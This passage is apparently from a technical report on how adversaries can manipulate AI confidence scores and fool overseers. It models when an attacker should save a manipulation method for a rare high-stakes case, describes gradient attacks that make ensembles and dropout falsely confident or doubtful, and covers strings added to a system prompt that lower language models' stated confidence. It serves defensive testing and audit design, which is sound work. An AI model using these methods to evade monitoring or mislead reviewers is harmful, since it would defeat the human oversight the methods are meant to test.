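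An overseer can calculate how many false alarms should pass before they stop responding. If a missed error is 50 times as bad as a review, as assumed earlier, responding is worthwhile when more than 2% of alarms are real. Laplace's rule of succession, which starts by treating every possible rate as equally likely, puts the chance that the next alarm is real at 1/(n + 2) after n false ones. That chance is still 8% after ten false alarms and doesn't fall below 2% until the 49th. On these numbers, an overseer who stops responding after two or three has stopped far too early. But the rule assumes that the next alarm is like the earlier ones, and an opponent who is conditioning the overseer intends it to be different.

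### What the false-alarm data show

A 1981 CIA paper tested whether false alarms help an attacker, using historical cases. Surprise followed in 92% of cases with earlier false alerts and 67% of cases without them. That looks like strong support for conditioning, but most of the difference disappears once the cases are split by whether the attacker also used deception:

| Cases in which surprise followed | Earlier false alerts | No earlier false alerts |
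|---|---|---|
| Attacker used deception | 23 of 23 (100%) | 106 of 115 (92%) |
| Attacker did not | 1 of 3 (33%) | 26 of 83 (31%) |
| All cases | 24 of 26 (92%) | 132 of 198 (67%) |

Deception was much more common in the cases with false alerts (23 of 26) than in the others (115 of 198), and it usually produced surprise whether or not there were false alerts. If the 26 cases with false alerts had matched the success rates in the right-hand column, about 85% of them would have ended in surprise. So deception accounts for about 18 of the 26 percentage points separating the two groups' surprise rates, which leaves about 7 that false alerts might explain.

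Even those 7 points could be due to chance. Only nine of the 138 deceptions failed to achieve surprise, and none of those nine were among the 23 with false alerts. If the failures were distributed at random, there would be an 18% probability of that happening. The three cases with false alerts but no deception are too few to show anything.

The US Army manual overstates the effect. It gives 67% as the success rate for deceptions without false alerts, but that figure includes the 83 cases in which the attacker used no deception. The correct rate is 92%.

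The CIA paper also found that attackers had rarely planned the false alerts, so Brest is a poor guide to how often opponents condition their targets on purpose. False alarms still matter to defenders, because a badly tuned monitor can lead reviewers to ignore its warnings without any help from an opponent. An opponent who notices this habit only has to trigger the kind of warning that reviewers already dismiss, which takes far fewer cases than flooding reviewers with doubtful ones.

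### Saving trust for a valuable case

Britain's double agents sent Germany true information so that the Germans would believe them about the Normandy landings. Each true report risked helping the enemy, but it also made a later lie more believable. Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) models how someone with uncertain motives earns trust by supplying accurate and valuable information, and when they benefit from exploiting that trust. In such a setting, a long accurate record is as consistent with a patient enemy as with a friend.

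The political scientist Axelrod (1979), in *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, worked out when to use a "resource", his term for anything that makes surprise possible, such as a double agent, a cracked code or a new weapon. He assumed that using it might reveal it. A dice game illustrates his model. In each round the player rolls one die, then either passes and pays the number rolled in dollars, or uses the resource, collects twice that number and ends the game. Using it on the first roll is worth $7 on average. The best policy is to wait for a three or higher, which is worth $8.25 on average. Waiting for a six loses $3 on average, because the cost of passing adds up.

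The general version replaces the die with any range of stakes. The opponent chooses a threshold t and uses the resource only when the stakes reach it. The chance of that in any round is p. Let S be the average stakes at or above the threshold and s the average below it. Using the resource gains E times the stakes, and the resource survives with probability Q. Holding back costs the stakes of that round. D is the chance that the whole contest ends after a round, or equivalently the rate at which the opponent discounts later gains. If V is the value of holding the resource at the start of a round, then

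V = p[E S + (1 − D) Q V] + (1 − p)[−s + (1 − D) V].

The first bracket is what the opponent gets by using the resource, including the value of still having it afterwards. The second is what the opponent gets by waiting. Collecting the terms in V gives

V(t) = [E p S − (1 − p) s] / [D + (1 − D)(1 − Q) p].

Suppose 95% of cases have stakes of 1 and the other 5% have stakes of 50. Let E = 2 and D = 1%, and suppose any use destroys the resource (Q = 0). An opponent who strikes at once has p = 1 and average stakes of 3.45, so the resource is worth 2 × 3.45 = 6.9. An opponent who waits for a high-stakes case has p = 0.05, so the resource is worth (5 − 0.95)/0.0595, or about 68. Waiting is worth almost ten times as much, even though there is a 16% chance that the contest ends before the opponent can strike.

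An overseer facing this opponent would see an honest signal in every routine case. Even if the signal were very well calibrated in those cases, the overseer could still learn almost nothing about the case the opponent is waiting for. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) draws the same lesson for computer security, warning defenders against judging their vulnerability by what they see when stakes are low or moderate. In 1979, Axelrod suggested that leaders may be most overconfident in predicting an opponent when the stakes become large.

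### How long an unused attack lasts

A method for manipulating confidence can stop working before anyone uses it, for example because the developer retrains the model. The 2014 paper allows for this by separating two probabilities. Persistence is the chance that a resource, such as this method, still works next period if the opponent doesn't use it now, and Stealth is the chance that it still works if the opponent does. The paper leaves out what the opponent loses by waiting.

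Persistence and Stealth both make a resource more valuable, but greater Persistence favors waiting, while greater Stealth favors using the resource sooner. Axelrod and Iliev worked through a case in which stakes from 1 to 6 are equally likely, later gains lose 10% of their value each period, and Stealth is half of Persistence. If Persistence is only 10%, the opponent does best to strike at any stakes, because the resource will probably be useless soon. If Persistence is 100%, the opponent does best to wait for stakes of 4 or more. If Persistence is instead fixed at 80%, raising Stealth from 10% to 80% lowers the best threshold for striking from 3 to 1, because an opponent who can strike repeatedly has less reason to wait.

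An opponent also gains more by waiting when a few cases have far higher stakes than the rest. With Persistence at 80% and Stealth at 40%, changing the six stakes to 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 raises the best threshold from the third-lowest value to the fourth-lowest.

Axelrod and Iliev cite evidence that attacks on software flaws unknown to the makers lasted 312 days on average, and that researchers independently rediscovered only 3 to 5% of the flaws found in two web browsers over three years. An unused flaw could therefore last a long time. But these figures are more than a decade old, and Axelrod and Iliev argue that more effort spent looking for flaws will shorten the time flaws last and lead attackers to strike sooner.

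Defenders of an AI system can limit how long an attack works by replacing the model or its sources often, but this may not stop an opponent from waiting. In the worked example above, waiting beats striking at once unless the chance of losing everything exceeds about 57% per round. A busy system gives an opponent many rounds between updates. If it handles 10,000 cases a day and the developer replaces it every 30 days, a one-in-a-thousand case will come up about 300 times between replacements. Axelrod noted a related effect in international politics. If the risk to a resource depends on time rather than on the number of events, the risk per event is higher in peacetime, when events are rare, which gives the owner a reason to use the resource earlier.

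### Resources that survive use

The worked example assumed that using the resource destroys it. Opponents often assume this too, and may be wrong. In the Second World War, the British developed chaff, strips of metal foil that fill a radar screen with false echoes. They delayed using it because they had no defence against it themselves and feared that the Germans would copy it. They first used it in the raids on Hamburg in July 1943. It was still useful the following June, when aircraft dropped tons of it before the Normandy landings, according to WW2 Days' *Allied Rewards Likely from Radar Station Raid*. The US Army manual concludes that fears of losing such a resource are often exaggerated. Double agents can also survive being used, like the one the Germans kept trusting even when the British tried to discredit him.

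A better chance of survival makes both policies more valuable in the worked example, but waiting remains better until survival is almost certain:

| Chance of surviving each use (Q) | Value of striking every time | Value of waiting for high stakes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.9 | 68 |
| 50% | 14 | 117 |
| 90% | 63 | 271 |
| 99% | 347 | 386 |
| 100% | 690 | 405 |

The two policies are equally good when Q is about 99.2%. This calculation assumes that the resource is equally likely to survive small and large uses. That seems doubtful for AI systems, because an overseer will probably investigate a disaster but may never notice a small error.

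Suppose instead that a high-stakes strike always exposes the method, while a routine strike exposes it only with probability x. Striking a routine case gains 2 and holding back loses 1, so striking is worth 3 more in that round. But it also risks the resource's future value, which is 0.99 × 68, or about 67. The opponent should leave routine cases alone if x is more than 3/67, or about 4.5%.

If auditors would detect one in ten manipulations of routine cases, an opponent who knows this has good reason to wait for a valuable case. The audits then find nothing, only because they have pushed the attack towards high-stakes cases. If the audits are too weak to deter manipulation of routine cases, the opponent may manipulate both kinds.

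### How far to trust the timing model

Evidence that opponents behave this way is thin. Axelrod and Iliev discuss four cases, one of which goes against their prediction. In September 2010 Japan detained the captain of a Chinese trawler, and China stopped exporting rare earths, materials needed to make electronics. China supplied 97% of the world's rare earth exports, and Japan released the captain within three days. Japan, the United States and other countries then invested in production outside China, so China couldn't use the same threat again. Axelrod and Iliev think China should have saved it for something more important, and a defender who relied on their model would have wrongly expected China to wait.

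The other three cases fit the model better, but Axelrod and Iliev judged the stakes, Persistence and Stealth after the events. For example, they suggest that China used its cyber espionage methods at low stakes because it expected them to become obsolete soon or its targets not to notice. The case can hardly count against the model when either explanation would account for early use.

Paulson and Griffin, in *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*, object that the stakes are too poorly defined to measure, since political leaders tend to treat every situation as high-stakes. They also point out that the model leaves out losses that follow discovery, such as diplomatic damage, and treats each round's stakes as independent of the last, whereas a crisis usually develops from one day to the next. The objection about independence could change the prediction, because Axelrod showed that waiting for a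 fixed threshold is the best rule in his model but not necessarily when the stakes in one round affect the next.

In Paulson and Griffin's simulations, the gains rose or fell at random by a fixed step over ten rounds. The best moment to strike was typically the last round when the step was 5, and usually around the first when it was 50. They conclude that large swings in future gains can favour striking early, whereas in the earlier model rare large stakes favour waiting. But they identified the best moment in each run after seeing the whole run, which a real opponent can't do, so their result is weak evidence about what an opponent would choose in advance. The objection about independent stakes still holds.

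Axelrod also assumed that the opponent's decision to use the resource doesn't affect the stakes. That is often false for AI systems. Someone who sends invoices to an automated payment system can build a good record with small ones and then submit a very large one. This opponent doesn't have to wait for a rare event, so the defender should also watch for a sudden rise in the value of cases from a source with a clean history.

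Axelrod notes that the historians Michael Howard and David Kahn dispute a popular example of extreme patience, the story that the British let the Germans bomb Coventry in 1940 to avoid revealing that they could read German codes.

The model is therefore more useful for explaining why a clean record can mislead than for predicting when an opponent will attack. Even without knowing the opponent's exact threshold, an overseer can see that routine cases are a poor test of high-stakes ones.

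### Choosing audits by stakes

Suppose an AI system handles 10,000 cases a day. Five hundred of them have stakes of 50 and the other 9,500 have stakes of 1. The overseer can audit 500 cases, which means finding the right answer without relying on the system's confidence. If the overseer picks cases at random, about 25 of the 500 will be high-stakes. An opponent who manipulates one high-stakes case has a 95% chance of escaping detection, so the expected undetected loss is 47.5.

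To limit the damage from a single strike, the overseer should choose audit rates that leave the same expected loss in both groups. If a is the audit rate for high-stakes cases and b the rate for routine ones, this requires

50(1 − a) = 1 − b, with 500a + 9,500b = 500.

The solution is to audit about 490 high-stakes cases and 10 routine ones. The expected undetected loss from one strike is then about 1, whichever kind of case the opponent chooses. This assumes that an audit always finds the manipulation, so the real loss would be higher.

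Ten routine audits a day can still find manipulation that happens often. If an opponent tampers with 1% of routine cases, 300 audits over a month have a 95% chance of including at least one tampered case. The low audit rate may also tempt an opponent to interfere with routine cases, which would give the overseer a chance to discover the method before the opponent uses it on something more valuable.

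The overseer should select high-stakes cases without looking at their confidence scores, because an opponent who creates false confidence will make sure that the important case doesn't look doubtful. The overseer also needs a measure of stakes that the opponent can't change, such as the size of a payment rather than an urgency rating that the AI system assigns after reading a document. The stakes should also reflect what the opponent could affect. Axelrod pointed out that a resource for deceiving an enemy about tanks is of little use in an air battle. Likewise, someone who can plant documents about building rules may have no way to influence a large payment.

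Overseers should keep results for routine and high-stakes cases separate. Suppose 5% of cases are high-stakes, and the system reports 99% confidence in every case but is right in 99% of routine cases and only 60% of high-stakes ones. In a random sample of all cases, its accuracy would be about 97%, so it would look only 2 percentage points too confident. In the high-stakes cases alone, the gap would be 39 points.

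To be 95% confident that the error rate on high-stakes cases is below 2%, the overseer needs to audit about 150 of them in a row without finding an error. Even then, the result shows little about cases with still larger stakes, because an opponent waiting for a case worth 5,000 would also leave a clean record on cases worth 50.

When valuable cases are rare, the overseer can add staged ones with known answers. If half of the apparent high-stakes cases in the worked example were staged, and the opponent couldn't tell which, the value of waiting would fall from 68 to about 26, because half of the strikes would gain nothing and expose the method. Staged cases would therefore make an attack less profitable, but the opponent would still do better by waiting than by striking at once.

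Splitting a large decision into smaller ones can remove that reason. Axelrod suggested designing treaties in stages of roughly equal importance, so that neither side reaches a point where breaking the agreement is especially rewarding. An overseer could release a large payment in instalments or give an AI system access to sensitive records a few at a time. If every case in the worked example had stakes of 3.45, an opponent would do best to strike immediately, for a gain of 6.9. But splitting the decision protects the overseer only if someone checks the result of each stage before allowing the next.

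## Testing the confidence scores of image classifiers

By attacking a confidence score before an opponent does, a tester can learn what future attacks could do, which audits of past cases can't show. Researchers have done this mostly with image classifiers, because an image contains thousands of numbers that an attacker can adjust slightly, and a program can calculate which adjustments matter most. Most of the methods date from 2017 to 2024, and researchers first tried them on networks that are small by today's standards. Tests from 2025 and 2026 have found that newer models are also vulnerable to such attacks.

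### Uncertainty as an alarm

Attackers make adversarial images by altering images slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. Researchers at first hoped that the classifier's uncertainty would expose these images. In 2017, Feinman and others used Monte Carlo dropout to reject any image on which the network's repeated predictions varied too much. According to Ledda and colleagues, the method caught 96% of adversarial images made from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and wrongly rejected 1% of ordinary images.

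The attacks in that test aimed only at the label. Carlini and Wagner then built an adaptive attack, which takes the defence into account. It caused a wrong label and pushed the variance below the detector's limit. It got past the detector 98% of the time but needed unusually large changes to the images. A later attack by Grosse and others raised confidence in the wrong label above 95% while keeping the uncertainty no higher than on the original image.

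A detector that no longer works still takes up the overseer's time with false alarms. If 10 of 10,000 images are adversarial, a detector with these rates would catch nine or ten of the original attacks and raise about 100 false alarms. Against the adaptive attack, it would probably catch none and still raise about 100 false alarms.

### Moving the score itself

Suppose an attacker targets only the uncertainty. Let x be the image, written as a list of colour values between 0 and 1. Let d be the change the attacker adds, and U(x + d) the uncertainty that the system then reports. The attacker tries to

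minimise or maximise U(x + d), with |d_i| ≤ ε for every colour value i.

Here ε is the perturbation budget, so 8/255 allows changes of up to 8 steps on the 0-to-255 scale. Minimising U creates false confidence, and maximising it creates false doubt.

The usual search method is projected gradient descent. The attacker calculates how a tiny change in each colour value would affect U, then moves every value a small step in the direction that changes U as intended. The attacker moves any value that exceeds the budget back to its edge and repeats the process. Ledda and colleagues took 150 steps of 0.002 against ensembles and dropout. Sixteen such steps are enough to use up a budget of 8/255, so most of the steps were left to refine the result.

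The attack fools an ensemble by making its networks agree. For example, five networks might give the label "cat" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. Their average is 0.7, and their variance (the average squared distance from that average) is 0.02. If a change to the image moves the probabilities to 0.97, 0.96, 0.95, 0.94 and 0.93, the variance drops to 0.0002. The measured uncertainty falls to a hundredth of its earlier value, although there is no better evidence that the image shows a cat. Dropout has the same weakness because it measures uncertainty by comparing repeated predictions from one network.

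Ledda and colleagues tried two versions of this attack. Their minimum variance attack directly reduces the spread between the networks' predictions. It could succeed by making all five networks predict 0.7, but an overseer who also measured how evenly the average prediction divides probability among the classes would still detect uncertainty. Their stabilising attack pushes every prediction towards the label that is already most likely, which lowers both measures. Probabilities that average m can't have a variance above m(1 − m), so when the average is 0.99, the variance is at most 0.0099.

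Attacks that also aim for a wrong label are less effective at lowering uncertainty. They have to move the image across the boundary between two classes, where predictions are most divided, so uncertainty rises before it falls. That is why Carlini and Wagner needed such large changes. A tester who stops an attack as soon as the label flips will therefore measure uncertainty near its peak and overestimate how well the alarm works.

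### Ensembles and dropout under attack

In 2023 Ledda and colleagues attacked Monte Carlo dropout, deep ensembles of five networks, and DUQ, a method that measures how far an image lies from the centre of the nearest class, using perturbation budgets from 1/255 to 8/255. All three methods were easy to manipulate, and the attacks that targeted only the uncertainty of ensembles and dropout did not reduce accuracy.

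The ensembles did worst, which surprised the researchers because ensembles have a reputation for reliability. The ensembles started with about as much variance as the networks trained with dropout, but attacks at 8/255 cut it to around 0.000001, compared with around 0.0001 for dropout.

The researchers also tested whether uncertainty scores could still pick out unfamiliar images under attack. They mixed 600 images from CIFAR-10 with 900 from CIFAR-100, whose classes the networks had never learned, and altered only the unfamiliar ones. Without an attack, the scores worked reasonably well for rejecting unfamiliar images first. As the attacker's budget grew, the system began rejecting familiar images before unfamiliar ones.

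An overseer who discards the 900 most uncertain images in this mixture should be left with the 600 familiar ones. If the uncertainty ranking is completely reversed, the overseer discards all 600 familiar images and 300 unfamiliar ones. The network's answers for the remaining 600 images are all wrong, because the correct classes aren't on its list.

The attacks were less effective on objects' outlines than on image labels. A network that marks the objects in a photograph has to switch from one class to another at each object's edge, and the minimum variance attack did little to reduce the uncertainty there. An attack that pushed the network towards labelling the whole image "background" reduced uncertainty everywhere, but only by erasing the objects from the network's output, which a person might notice.

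### Making right answers look doubtful and wrong ones sure

An attacker can do more damage by lowering the confidence scores of correct labels and raising those of wrong ones. *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) describes a simple way to do this. The attacker calculates whether raising or lowering each colour value would increase the network's confidence in its current label, then changes every value in that direction if the label is wrong, or in the opposite direction if it is right. If this changes the label, the attacker halves the size of the change and tries again, up to 15 times.

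Ten images are enough to show the effect. Eight of the ten answers are right, and the overseer acts on the five most confident:

| | Confidence in right answers (%) | Confidence in wrong answers (%) | Average (%) | Right among the top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 99, 97, 95, 93, 91, 88, 85, 82 | 65, 60 | 85.5 | 5 |
| After | 89, 87, 85, 83, 81, 80, 78, 77 | 98, 97 | 85.5 | 3 |

Accuracy stays at 80% and average confidence at 85.5%. But the overseer now acts on two wrong answers, and the accepted answers are less accurate (60%) than the full set. The five cases left for review are all correct. Reviewers who find no errors may conclude that the system is too cautious and mistakenly ask for a lower cut-off.

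Galil and El-Yaniv's attack made a real network's confidence scores almost as misleading as possible. The network, EfficientNet-B0, correctly labelled 77.7% of images on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. With full access to the network and a budget of 0.005, or about 1.3/255, the attack left that accuracy unchanged, but nearly all of the network's 20% most confident answers were now wrong.

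The damage was summarized by averaging the error rate among accepted answers over every possible acceptance rate. For a network with overall error rate e, the worst possible average is e + e ln(1/e), which is 0.56 here. A random confidence ranking would give about 0.22 and a perfect one about 0.03. The attack raised EfficientNet-B0's average from 0.07 to 0.55.

The attacker needs to know which answers are right, or have another model that can guess. Galil and El-Yaniv point out that some attackers wouldn't care which answers are right. Someone trying to bankrupt a lender could raise confidence in every "approve" decision and lower it in every "refuse" decision.

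Their results on ensembles conflict with those of Ledda and colleagues. When the attacker had only stand-in networks, a budget of 0.005 raised the average error from 0.07 to 0.44 for a single ResNet50, a widely used image network, and from 0.06 to 0.28 for an ensemble of five. When the attacker had full access, the average error for ensembles rose about eightfold, much as it did for a single network, so ensembles lost most of their advantage.

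The two teams also used different attacks and measures. Ledda and colleagues refined each change over many steps and compared how far the variance fell. A fall in variance needn't matter if the ranking survives, but their test with unfamiliar images showed that the ranking failed too. Together, the results suggest that an ensemble helps against an attacker who can't obtain its networks and does little against one who can. Obtaining some of them may be enough. When Obadinma and colleagues averaged the predictions of two different networks and attacked the pair using only one of them, average confidence still fell from 92% to 71% with one method and to 64% with another.

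### Four calibration attacks

In 2024, Obadinma and colleagues tested their four attacks, including in a setting where the attacker could see a network's scores but not its internal workings. The table gives their results on CIFAR-100 for ResNet-50 (88.1% accurate) and a Vision Transformer, a newer design (93.5% accurate). Each query is one altered image submitted to the network.

| Attack | ResNet calibration error | ResNet average confidence | ResNet queries | Transformer calibration error | Transformer average confidence | Transformer queries |
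|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2% | 91.6% | – | 6.4% | 88.2% | – |
| Underconfidence | 54.0% | 46.5% | 74 | 57.2% | 40.4% | 119 |
| Overconfidence | 12.4% | 99.6% | 16 | 4.3% | 97.4% | 525 |
| Maximum miscalibration | 60.6% | 50.2% | 73 | 61.6% | 43.1% | 105 |
| Random confidence | 55.8% | 51.4% | 69 | 54.9% | 47.1% | 106 |

The overconfidence attack made the Transformer's calibration error smaller. Before the attack, its average confidence was about 5 percentage points below its accuracy, and afterwards it was about 4 points above. An overseer who tracked only the size of the error would have seen an improvement and missed that the model had become overconfident.

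The maximum miscalibration attack could in theory produce a calibration error close to 100%. With K classes and accuracy q, it would raise confidence to 100% on every wrong answer and lower it to 1/K on every right answer, the lowest confidence the top label can have. The calibration error would be 1 − q/K, or 99% for ResNet-50. Obadinma and colleagues say the attack fell short of this because they limited the number of steps. Their objective also stops improving once the top two classes tie, which can happen with both near 50%. A tester who wants to find the lowest possible confidence should therefore use a different objective.

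Lowering confidence took fewer queries than raising it. Starting from images that ResNet-50 labelled with about 90% confidence, a 10-point drop took 8.5 queries on average and a 10-point rise took 36.5. For the Transformer, the figures were 20 and 884. With graph classifiers, lowering confidence took more effort than raising it, but those attacks aimed for a much larger drop.

Similar changes in percentage points can also change the odds by very different factors. Going from 90% to 80% divides the odds by 2.25, while going from 90% to 99% multiplies them by 11. The factors are closer when starting from 80%, where lowering ResNet-50's confidence by ten points took 6.5 queries and raising it by ten took 9.8.

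Researchers have neglected attacks that lower confidence. Ledda and colleagues described underconfidence attacks in 2023 but ran only overconfidence attacks. *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack* (2025) argues that defences also mostly address overconfident errors, and proposes generating images that make a network underconfident.

Detectors for adversarial images gave little protection against attackers who could see only the scores. On CIFAR-100, the detector SpectralDefense perfectly separated clean images from those altered by an ordinary attack, with an AUROC of 1, but its AUROC was only 0.52, barely better than guessing, for the overconfidence version of the same attack. The detectors did better against overconfidence attacks by someone with full access to the network, with AUROCs between 0.89 and 0.97.

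### Tests on newer models

High uncertainty is still proposed as a warning of attack, even though attackers have found ways to bypass it. *Uncertainty Quantification In Surface Landmines and UXO Classification Using MC Dropout* (2025) describes a classifier for landmines and other unexploded weapons. On one image, dropout uncertainty rose from 0.222 to 2.454 after an attack, and to 5.614 after an attack with a larger budget. The network mislabelled both altered versions. The paper takes the higher uncertainty as a sign that the model can signal unreliable predictions. But these standard attacks aimed only to change the label, so the result doesn't show what would happen if the attacker also tried to keep uncertainty low.

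An attack may lower a model's measured uncertainty even when the attacker isn't trying to. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (Lu, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tested CLIP, a model that labels images by comparing them with written descriptions. A standard attack limited to a perturbation of 1/255 cut CLIP's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 88% to 10%. CLIP's measured uncertainty often fell as well, so an overseer watching for a rise would often have missed the attack. The paper reports the same trend on several other image datasets.

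The most thorough recent test, by Khanmohammadi and colleagues in August 2026, covered four models that answer questions about images. They attacked seven confidence scores, including token probability and several small classifiers trained to judge from a model's internal activity whether its answer was right. Across twelve combinations of model and question set, the typical AUROC was between 0.72 and 0.83 on clean images. When the attacker knew which answers were right, it fell to 0.09 or lower in every combination, even though the answers stayed the same word for word.

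Keeping the answer the same fixes only which word or word fragment is most likely at each position, so the attack might have worked by shifting the probabilities of all the others. The researchers tested this by limiting how far the full set of probabilities could move. About 62% of the effect remained for one of the scores.

The simulated overseer used a cut-off that let through 10% of wrong answers on clean images. In the worst case, an attack aimed at a different confidence score made the overseer accept 85% of the errors it had previously rejected. For one model and question set, accuracy among accepted answers fell from 74% to 18%.

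Half of the answers in that test were wrong by design, so those percentages need adjusting for a system that is usually right. If the model were right 90% of the time and the overseer accepted right and wrong answers each at the same rate as in the test, 96% of the accepted answers would be right without an attack and 67% with one, compared with 90% if the overseer accepted every answer.

These results are limited to models with 2 to 12 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest current ones. An altered image that worked on one model generally failed on others. On long answers, the scores based on internal activity held up for two of the four models, with AUROCs of about 0.6, and the researchers couldn't explain why. They also didn't attack methods that involve asking a model the same question several times.

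### A test protocol

A tester should first specify the exact confidence score and cut-off the overseer will use, along with any resizing or compression applied to images beforehand. The tester should set the cut-off on clean data and keep it fixed during the attack. The tester should also save each altered image as an ordinary file and run the classifier on that file. Galil and El-Yaniv did serious damage by changing pixel values by at most 0.0005 on a 0-to-1 scale, but that is about an eighth of one step on the 0-to-255 scale, so saving the image would normally round such a change away.

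For each image, the tester then looks for the lowest and highest confidence that an attack can produce without changing the label. Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, call the equivalent range of uncertainty values the uncertainty span. With this range, the tester doesn't have to guess the attacker's aim, because any attack on the score has to end within it.

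The ranges also show how badly a cut-off could fail. Let R be the number of right answers that stay above the cut-off even at their lowest confidence, and W the number of wrong answers that can rise above it. Accuracy among accepted answers could then fall to

R / (R + W).

Suppose 800 of 1,000 answers are right, and the overseer normally accepts 600 right answers and 20 wrong ones, so 97% of accepted answers are right. If an adversary can push all but 150 of the right answers below the cut-off and get 100 wrong ones above it, that share could drop to 60%.

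A model's resistance to wrong labels is a poor substitute for this measurement. In the 2024 study, Ledda and colleagues measured the span for 15 CIFAR-10 models trained to resist adversarial images. The model that ranked eighth at resisting wrong labels had the widest average span, 0.92 out of a maximum of 2.3, while the thirteenth-ranked model had a span of only 0.34. When the researchers altered unfamiliar images to look familiar to the eighth-ranked model, its AUROC for telling familiar from unfamiliar images fell from 0.84 to 0.35.

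Budgets of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 would cover the range that most of these studies used, and the tester should report results at each. The 2024 study used 8/255 for the small images of CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. A larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does, so an attack that does less harm at a larger budget isn't working properly. Galil and El-Yaniv saw this in some of their results and suspected that their attack's steps were too large.

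One attack isn't enough. The tester should try at least four:

- an attack with full access, aimed at the exact score the overseer reads
- an attack with full access, aimed at the network's ordinary class probabilities
- an attack that can only submit images and see the scores
- an attack built on a different model and tried on this one

Attacking a classifier's class probabilities can work better than attacking its confidence score directly. Galil and El-Yaniv tested both attacks on SelectiveNet, a network that learns when to reject an image. The error rate among its accepted answers rose from 0.7% to 7.7% when they attacked the part that decides whether to reject, and to 8.3% when they attacked the class probabilities. Attacking the class probabilities also did more damage than the direct attack against dropout at larger attack budgets.

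The last two attacks on the list protect against a misleading pass. Some networks give an attacker no useful information about which way to change each colour value, so attacks that need it fail even though others might succeed. One model in the 2024 study had the narrowest span, 0.15, but Ledda and colleagues marked the result as unreliable for this reason.

The tester should run each attack with knowledge of the right answers, to find the worst case, and again without it, to see what a more typical opponent could do. The test set should include unfamiliar images. The results should then cover the failures that ordinary monitoring hides:

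| What the overseer sees | What may have happened | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy is unchanged | Wrong answers now score higher than right ones | AUROC, and accuracy among accepted answers |
| Average confidence is unchanged | Confidence has risen on errors and fallen on right answers | Average confidence for right and wrong answers separately |
| Calibration error has fallen | A hesitant system has become overconfident | Confidence minus accuracy, keeping the sign |
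| Reviewers find few errors | Errors no longer reach the reviewers | Accuracy in a random sample of accepted answers |
| The system rejects few unfamiliar images | Altered images look familiar to it | The rejection rate on images known to be unfamiliar |

The signed calibration error isn't enough by itself, because overconfidence on some images can cancel out underconfidence on others. The maximum miscalibration attack left ResNet-50's average confidence 38 points below its accuracy, so the model looked only underconfident, even though the attack had also raised its confidence in wrong answers. The tester should also report the AUROC on clean images, because a score that doesn't depend on the image would be impossible to manipulate by changing the image, but useless to the overseer.

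It is best to set the pass mark before running the test. An overseer might require, for example, that accepted answers remain at least 98% accurate at a perturbation budget of 4/255. The number of images limits what a pass can show. If an attack fails to raise any of 300 randomly chosen wrong answers above the confidence cut-off, the tester can be 95% confident that the same attack would succeed on fewer than 1% of similar errors. A better attack might succeed on many more.

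## Testing the confidence of language models

An attacker can change a colour value in an image by one step out of 255, but words don't allow such small changes. Replacing even one word can alter a question's meaning, and then the model may have good reason to change its confidence. A test on text therefore has to limit changes in meaning, for example by using a second program to score how similar the old and new versions are. An attacker can also leave the question unchanged and plant a poisoned document.

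### Stated percentages

Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, tested attacks that all aimed to lower the confidence percentages language models state. The attacker could see the model's output but nothing inside the model, and could alter the user's question, the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), or the worked example that shows the model how to report its confidence.

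The researchers asked for confidence in four ways. In the first, the model gave its answer and a percentage directly. In the second, it reasoned step by step first, and in the third, it rated its confidence in each step before rating the final answer. In the fourth, it answered several times, and the researchers took the most common answer and averaged the percentages. Most tests used Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5, with smaller checks on Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o. The questions came from MedMCQA (medicine), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions that take several steps to answer).

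Replacing, swapping or removing words in the question lowered average confidence by 7.6 percentage points across the two main models. Confidence fell by an average of about 13 points when the model rated each step, 8 when it answered several times, and 4 or 5 with the other two methods. Rating each step also produced lower confidence before any attack, and Obadinma and Zhu concluded that methods that produce lower confidence are the most vulnerable to attack.

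The drop in confidence also depended on which text was attacked. With the direct and step-by-step methods, the same kind of attack lowered confidence by about 11 points when applied to the system prompt, 9 when applied to the worked example, and 5 when applied to the question. The system prompt applies to every question, so an attacker who can edit it needs to succeed only once.

The paper's headline figure, a fall in confidence of up to 30%, comes from adding one fixed string of words to the system prompt. That string lowered Llama-3-8B's average confidence by 29.5 points on one question set when the model reasoned step by step. Across all question sets and methods, such strings lowered confidence by 10.3 points for Llama-3-8B and only 1.6 for GPT-3.5. Random words about uncertainty lowered it by less than one point.

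The attacks often changed answers as well. Altering words in the question changed 42% of the answers that had been right, and in some tests adding a string changed all of them. But on Llama-3-8B, adding random words changed 45% of right answers on average, compared with 56% for strings chosen to lower confidence, so most of the changes caused by those strings would probably have happened with any distracting words.

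A drop in confidence may be warranted when a model's answer changes. If the model switches from a right answer to a wrong one, for example, the drop gives the overseer a useful warning. Obadinma and Zhu saw the largest changes in confidence where the answer changed, but in a further test they found that an attack could lower confidence without relying on answer changes. A tester should therefore report confidence separately for answers that stayed right and answers that became wrong.

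The greater danger for an overseer may be that the models' stated confidence moved so little when it should have. On sentences altered only to cause wrong answers, accuracy fell, but stated confidence dropped by at most 5%. The researchers also deleted words from questions, starting with the most important. The models changed more and more of their answers, but their average confidence moved by less than 15%, even when most of the question was gone.

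Obadinma and Zhu did not try to raise confidence, so their results provide little evidence about false confidence. They argued that there is less room to raise it because models already report high percentages. That limits how far an average can rise, but an attacker who wants one wrong answer to be accepted may need only a small increase. If a model gives a wrong answer 90% confidence and the cut-off is 98%, a rise of 8 points is enough.

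The defences tested against the attack mostly failed. Rewording the prompt changed the stated confidence on 34 to 92% of questions even without an attack, and small random changes to the prompt did so on at least 71%. Neither defence reduced the attack's effect much. Two filters meant to catch suspicious prompts missed most of the attacked ones. All four models are now old, so these figures don't show how a current model will behave, but they are a reason to test one.

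### Token probabilities and hidden triggers

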